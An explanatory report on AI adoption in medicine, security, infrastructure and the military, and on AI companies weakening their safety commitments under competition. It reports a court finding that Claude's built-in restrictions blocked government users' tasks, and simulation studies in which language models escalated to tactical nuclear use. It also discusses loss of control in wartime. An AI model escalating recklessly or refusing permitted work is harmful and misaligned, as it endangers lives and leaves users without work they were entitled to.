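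A simulated case also ends with a diagnosis, while a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient before the tests come back, notice when the patient gets worse, and take responsibility for the result. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test whether the system works there.

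### Where AI already decides

Regulators have let AI make medical decisions alone only in narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides, without needing a doctor to interpret the image, whether the patient should see a specialist. In the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation, the system correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild damage and about 90% of those without it. The disease usually develops slowly, so a later examination may still catch a missed case.

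In January 2026, Utah started a pilot that lets AI software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes addictive painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew prescriptions without their review. The software only continues treatment that a doctor has started, and the state can end the pilot.

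AI is gaining authority in these fields much more slowly than test scores alone would suggest. If accuracy on hard cases determined who got authority, AI would already have more of it than generalists do. Regulators have instead looked for tasks with clear limits, where someone can catch mistakes later.

A hospital may find it hard to stop using AI even when the AI only gives advice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it, but in only 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose some of their skill, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off, at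 least for a while, than if the centres had never used it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anyone with a capable model can search a program for security flaws without a regulator's approval. Attackers can use similar models, so a company gains little safety by refusing to look. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded for 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers use only about 1.4% of flaws, but that share has stayed steady, so the number they use has probably also more than doubled.

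Repairing software flaws takes longer than finding them because somebody has to understand the flaw, change the program without breaking it, and persuade users to install the new version. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, or about 4%, and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the other flaws may be minor or recent, and the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

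Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so operators who wait to test the patch are exposed in the meantime. If they rush the testing, the patch may break something. An organisation that installs 500 patches a year, one in 1,000 of which causes an outage, can expect an outage every two years. If the number of patches doubles and rushed testing doubles the failure rate, it can expect two outages a year, four times as many.

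A single bad update can do widespread damage when many organisations depend on the same software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly and staff had to repair them by hand. AI didn't cause this accident, but it shows that withdrawing an update doesn't necessarily undo its effects.

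### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported on these failures in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said its outage did not stem from AI. Officials tied only the NSA's outage to AI, and only indirectly. The US director of national intelligence blamed it on the hurried patching of flaws that AI had found.

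One case makes it plausible that hasty patching is dangerous, but it can't show how common the problem is. Unrelated outages sometimes happen in the same week by chance, and after the first few, journalists look harder for more. If hasty patching is making outages more frequent, many months of operators' own records of what caused each outage should show it.

### Advice for power and water companies

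Official guidance tries to keep AI out of the tightly coupled core of essential services. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, the UK and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

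The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for important decisions and to have a way to run the equipment if the AI fails. They recommend sending data out of the control system for an AI to analyse, instead of giving the AI standing access to the system. They also advise against relying on large language models, the kind behind chatbots and most AI agents, for safety decisions. Staff who depend on AI may forget how to do the work manually.

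Like Stix and colleagues, the agencies want operators to limit what an AI system is able and allowed to do. If a model only predicts when a pump will wear out, a mistake may cost the company some money, but if it also controls the pump, a mistake could cut off a town's water. The agencies' guidance isn't binding, though, and customers would bear much of the harm from a failure.

### What makes AI hard to withdraw

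Licensing slowed the adoption of AI in both taxis and medicine, but it also made the systems easier to withdraw. A company that needs a permit has to keep records for the regulator, and the regulator can revoke the permit without first proving harm in court. Developers don't need a permit to release a general-purpose agent, so they can expand faster, but there may be no authority ready to order them to scale back.

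Central ownership makes it faster both to expand the use of a system and to withdraw it. Waymo could add thousands of cars with the same software, and it could also take all of them off the freeway. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly switch it off. But if anyone can download and run the model, its developer has no way to recall the copies.

Withdrawing an AI system also requires an alternative to it. Waymo's passengers can still take city streets or hire a human driver, so the freeway ban mostly made their trips longer. If driverless cars carried half a city's passengers and most professional drivers had found other jobs, the regulator would face much more pressure to leave the cars running despite the same safety problem. A good safety record makes losing the alternative more likely, because organizations have little reason to pay for a spare workforce when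 a system rarely fails. Hospitals and power companies can slow this loss by having staff practise without AI, but the practice costs money every year and seems wasteful until they need it.

Stopping the use of AI is even harder when there are opponents. A software company that stops using AI to find flaws becomes more vulnerable, because attackers will keep looking for them. The company may therefore go on using a tool whose results it can't keep up with, even if it would prefer that nobody had the tool. By contrast, a city that bans driverless taxis doesn't become more vulnerable to another city that allows them.

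## Military use of AI and rivalry between states

A state can't count on its rivals to stop using military AI if it stops, so it has a reason to keep expanding its own use even when it doubts the technology is reliable, and to resist limits set by anyone else. In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to lift two such limits.

The two sides were arguing about which people should control a military AI system, so the dispute wasn't a case of people losing control. But one of the limits banned the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and permission to do that is among the most dangerous that people could give an AI system.

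### What each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept later sued for the records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies.

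*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

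Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons ban mainly by telling the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for such work, given the harm a mistake might do. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. The weapons ban has more to do with loss of control, because the surveillance ban guards against people misusing a system that works.

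The department thought that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to fight a lawful war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Few commanders would accept that in a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

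In practice the bans gave Anthropic little control. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them through software or see how the department was using Claude.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

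Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that he wanted the United States and other democracies to use AI to defend themselves. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

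The formal letter was narrower and, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On the day the letter arrived, Michael was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

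The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which ended around 1 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still moving its classified work off Claude on 11 September. The department wanted to drop this supplier and others were eager to replace it, but the change took more than six months.

### Two courts and two laws

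The government relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
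| Ruling on Anthropic | Label set aside, 27 August | Label upheld, 25 September |

The California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. It also found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude once the department was using it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before approving it. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

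A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". At least one of these occasions involved a public health agency using Claude's ordinary commercial version.

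The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad ones. It answered the point about deployed models by saying that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

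Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to target deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being blacklisted. If she is right, a company with doubts about a military use now has a reason to keep quiet about them.

The label under the 2018 law still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On 20 November, Morse expected that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case,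 because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy, though OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force when it was signed.

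OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it operates its own safety software there. OpenAI says this lets it verify that the department respects its limits. If so, it may be able to see more of how the department uses its models than Anthropic could, even though it accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. Read literally, the appeals court's reasoning could apply to OpenAI too, since software that can block a request also lets a supplier deny the military a function.

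Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and The Information reported a similar agreement with Google in April. By the end of August, the department's general portal offered ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't stop the military from getting AI on the terms it wanted, but its objection about reliability may apply to its rivals' models too.

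### Paperwork, analysis, planning and targeting

Most military uses of AI are much less dangerous than autonomous weapons:

| Use | What a mistake might do | When people can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Delay an order for spare parts | Usually within days |
| Intelligence analysis | Give commanders a false belief | Until somebody acts on it |
| Planning | Send troops to the wrong place | Before they move, and sometimes after |
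| Targeting | Kill the wrong people | Only before the strike |

Mistakes in intelligence analysis can lead to attacks on the wrong target. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence staff had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The strike itself went as planned. An AI system that only summarises intelligence could cause the same kind of accident, even without permission to fire.

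The US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran, and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. How much protection human review gives depends on how long the reviewers have to decide. If ten officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing 1,000 targets proposed by software between them, they have six minutes for each target. If better software proposes 10,000 a day, they have 36 seconds. A person still approves every strike, but is much less likely to notice a mistake, such as a target that is actually an embassy.

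### When speed makes review costly

Suppose a ship detects a missile six minutes before it would hit. Identifying the missile takes one minute and firing an interceptor takes another, which leaves an officer four minutes to decide. If the enemy develops a missile that would hit three minutes after detection, the officer has only one minute. If it would hit in under two, even a fully automatic defence has to become faster. Each side can describe its own change as a response to the other's.

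Secrecy about military AI can push rival states to automate further. Satellite images can show how many ships and missile launchers a state has, but not whether their software needs an officer's approval before it acts. A government that doesn't know how much its rival has automated may assume the worst and automate more itself, which then confirms the rival's fears. Because of this secrecy, an agreement to require human approval would also be hard to verify.

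Removing human review also removes a chance to catch false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. If two rivals each had a warning system that raised one false alarm a year, and officers recognised 99% of them, the two sides together would respond to a false alarm about once in 50 years. If both responded automatically, they would do so about twice a year. Two automated forces could also react to each other, so one side's error could quickly trigger a response from the other.

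People make deadly mistakes under time pressure too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after misreading information that their equipment had recorded correctly. Software might have done better. Automation can therefore reduce individual accidents, but it can also make a series of them harder to stop.

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, describes military AI as a race and concludes that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. It sets a goal of giving the armed forces new models within 30 days of their public release and requires the "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts.

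### Why commanders want weapons that obey

Commanders have little use for a weapon that does not follow orders or that attacks their own side. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended giving operators more control over the system. In this case, the military had its own reasons to increase human involvement, much like those Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have.

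The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which was updated in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers have to test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The department can waive the reviews when the need is urgent, and it can also change the directive.

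The department's complaints about Claude also reflect a wish for control. In his memo, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and raised concerns about hidden biases. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the California court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. If unpredictability justifies excluding Claude from military systems, it also calls for caution with the models replacing it.

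The quality of testing depends on the staff and time devoted to it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons from 94 people to about half that. It is also easier to test whether a missile hits a particular kind of ship than whether a general-purpose model will behave sensibly in a war unlike any it has encountered.

British policy also seeks both human involvement and faster strikes. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. A person can be involved in such a system, but its purpose is to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it.

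In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can halt them at any time. Its armed forces also describe future war as "intelligentised" and are investing heavily in AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement shows that rivals can accept a limit when both fear the same accident. But it covers only one kind of decision, has no means of verification, and leaves out the intelligence and warnings that would inform that decision.

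### Language models in simulated crises

AI could influence people's decisions in a nuclear crisis even if it had no authority to launch weapons. Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of rival states.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models played two nuclear powers in crises over issues such as territory and a government's survival. Each turn, they assessed the opponent, sent a public signal and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

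At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other side's cities were rare. No model surrendered or made a full concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This suggests that a model tested without time pressure might behave differently in a real crisis.

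The rules of the game explain part of this result. Payne included accidents, which made an action more severe than the player had chosen, and these occurred in 86% of the games. The models also had only a text description of the situation, and no lives depended on their choices. The games show that models with extensive safety training don't reliably treat nuclear weapons as forbidden, but they don't measure how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

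Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues used a different design in an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which eight copies of a model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested five models in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the similarity to Payne's results is more informative than the exact numbers.

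Unlike those two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people playing the same game, in this case 214 national security experts responding to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts largely agreed on general strategy but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling the models to play extreme characters, such as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", did not significantly change their choices. Military staff who used such models to predict how an unusual foreign leader might react could therefore be misled.

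### Wars between smaller powers

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't fought between great powers. It considers whether such conflicts make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control over AI.

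The first hypothesis matters for loss of control because a great-power war would greatly strengthen the pressure to automate. The paper estimates the chance that a smaller war grows into a great-power war by multiplying the chance that great powers join opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. Suppose great powers have already joined opposing sides, the chance of serious pressure to escalate is 10%, and diplomacy fails in 5% of such cases. The chance of a great-power war is then 0.5%. If faster weapons raise the chance of serious pressure to 20% and, by leaving less time for diplomacy, raise its failure rate to 10%, the chance of a great-power war becomes 2%, four times as high.

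On loss of control itself, Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways in which smaller wars could raise the risk:

- **Pressure to deploy.** A government short of time and money may use a system before anyone has tested it properly. But it may also prefer a weaker system that it can predict, so the effect depends on how much performance safety costs.
- **Wider affordances.** A state that has lost many officials and officers in a long war may let AI do their work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. The danger would be smaller if AI helped the remaining staff and they kept the ability to overrule it.
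- **Difficulty noticing and stopping failures.** When many different AI systems and people interact in a war, it may be hard to tell what has gone wrong, which system is responsible and how to intervene. Better AI monitoring could make this easier.

The paper calls this hypothesis the most speculative of the three. It gives rough likelihoods for the other two but none for loss of control, because there is too little evidence for even an approximate estimate. It doesn't claim to have established the link and treats the subject as a priority for further research.

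All three routes also depend on smaller powers or armed groups getting highly capable AI. Open-weight models are the most obvious way for that to happen. A government fighting for survival could run such a model on its own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer could not switch it off.

### How close the race is

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October, before Moonshot released Kimi's weights, that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

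These figures only approximate the gap between the two countries. They leave out China's closed models, which may be better than its open ones, and the unreleased models of the leading American companies. They also come from benchmarks, which may not reflect how useful a model would be to an army.

A close race makes caution seem harder to justify. Six weeks of extra safety testing would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 6% of a two-year lead. The country behind also has more reason to hurry if it thinks it can catch up. Governments act on what they believe about the gap, and neither can see the other's best models, so a mistaken belief that the race is close could create the same pressure to hurry.

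For armed forces, though, a three-month lead in AI models may matter less than the time it takes to put them into service. Anthropic needed 18 months to get the security clearance for classified work, six times as long as the gap Raschka measured. The quickest way for a military to get ahead may therefore be to shorten its own checks, as Hegseth's 30-day goal would do. Those checks include wasteful paperwork, but also tests that could reveal a dangerous fault.

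A close race could also make restraint easier, because a government that expects its rival to catch up within months can't expect much lasting advantage from rushing. That argument is weaker if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A government that believed a three-month lead would soon become decisive would have a strong reason to protect that lead, even if it were wrong.

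## Competition between AI companies and their safety commitments

An AI company that slows down to make its models safer may fall behind rivals that don't. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which was the first published framework for managing catastrophic risks from a company's own models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, so a change at Anthropic could spread to them.

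### What Anthropic promised before and after

The old version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) listed dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need once it had them. If Anthropic had a model it couldn't yet secure, it promised not to train another that was as capable. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of protections against theft of the model's weights.

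A footnote made an exception to the promise, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of these levels without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed lower safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic widened the exception in 2024.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing protections, but security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state is now only a recommendation.

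Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, but Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

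The new policy also replaced a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later it adopted a much higher threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same ground. The timing doesn't prove that it wanted to escape the requirement, but a threshold constrains a company only weakly if the company can raise it as its models get close.

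Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. It also requires that at least 200 employees receive completely unredacted risk reports, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had to receive them.

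### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it paused and others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

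Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. The federal government had also put competitiveness ahead of safety. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND thinks its highest security standard can't currently be met without help from national security agencies.

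To comply with its old policy, Anthropic built software that blocks dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on the full set of ASL-3 safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost. A promise can therefore change what a company does, but this one ended before it became expensive to keep.

### What critics said

Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that admits what it won't do. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which can cover models it uses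 only internally.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments. A report in which the company admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

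Critics' most awkward objection for Anthropic is that if the problem needs collective action, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replies that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that some of its ideas about slowing AI development were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz answers that when a company circulates a bill, people normally assume it is asking for what is in the bill.

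On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the AI safety researcher Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

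"Quietly weakened" is an unfair description in the statement of how Anthropic changed its pledges, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The charge about reputation is stronger, because investors and recruits may have joined when the promise to pause looked firmer than it was. The statement includes no claim that Anthropic's rivals are safer.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenges the idea that a company may build dangerous technology because it would do so more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure what the right choice is in those circumstances, but argues that anyone who builds the technology takes on a greater duty to change them.

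### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

Anthropic's rivals had similar clauses before it rewrote its policy:

| Framework | What can loosen the safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The industry-wide measures bind it only in limited situations | It must explain its decision in a risk report, and its board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
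| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar protections | It sets no specific conditions for this case |

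OpenAI's clause is the narrowest because it applies only after a rival has released something. Its requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits a downward spiral. If two companies both followed that rule, neither could use the other to justify having weaker safeguards than the other's. But a third company with hardly any safeguards would let both of them weaken theirs substantially.

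Companies have loosened other limits too. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans were a different kind of promise, but rivals again moved in the same direction.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety.

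Suppose two teams are competing, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, where full safety is 1. Team A has a capability of 0.6 and team B has 0.5. If both choose full safety, A wins with −0.4 to B's −0.5. If B cuts its safety to 0.8, its score rises to −0.3 and it beats A. To win, A then has to cut its own safety below 0.9, after which B can cut further, and so can A.

How far competing teams cut safety depends on how much each minds losing. Suppose team A leads team B by 0.1, and each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If B thinks a safe victory for A is no better than a disaster, B has nothing to lose and will cut its safety to zero. A can then keep a safety level of only 0.1, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If B thinks A's safe victory is half as good as its own, the cutting stops when A is at 0.2 and B is at 0.1.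 B could still win by going slightly lower, but a victory at that safety level would be worth just under 0.1 to B, and A's victory is already worth 0.1 to it. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With the same preferences but a lead of 0.4, A could keep a safety level of 0.8, and the chance would fall to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information can too. The table solves the model for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to two, and who think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster:

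| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two, so the leader can take fewer precautions before it falls behind. But if teams hardly mind losing and know only their own capability, a third team can slightly lower the risk, because the best of three is usually more capable than the best of two. Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk because a weak team can see that caution will make it lose, and a team with a small lead can see that even modest caution could lose it that lead. A team that knows nothing about capabilities gives up some safety for only a modest gain in its chance of winning.

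The model has one race, one winner and one decision about safety, whereas real companies release several AI models a year and the lead changes hands. Safety work in the model only slows a team down, but in practice some of it also makes products more reliable. In the model, teams can't make agreements, no government can intervene, and everyone judges the risk correctly. Because of these simplifications, its percentages don't indicate the real chance of a disaster. The model is more useful for showing that sensible teams can end up taking a risk that none of them would choose if they could decide together.

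### Would the companies slow down together?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it urges the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter is based on the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. It asks for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate pause.

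A copy of the public list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the number had reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Worry about the pace clearly isn't confined to a few dissenters, although the signatories chose to sign and so can't be taken to represent all the companies' staff.

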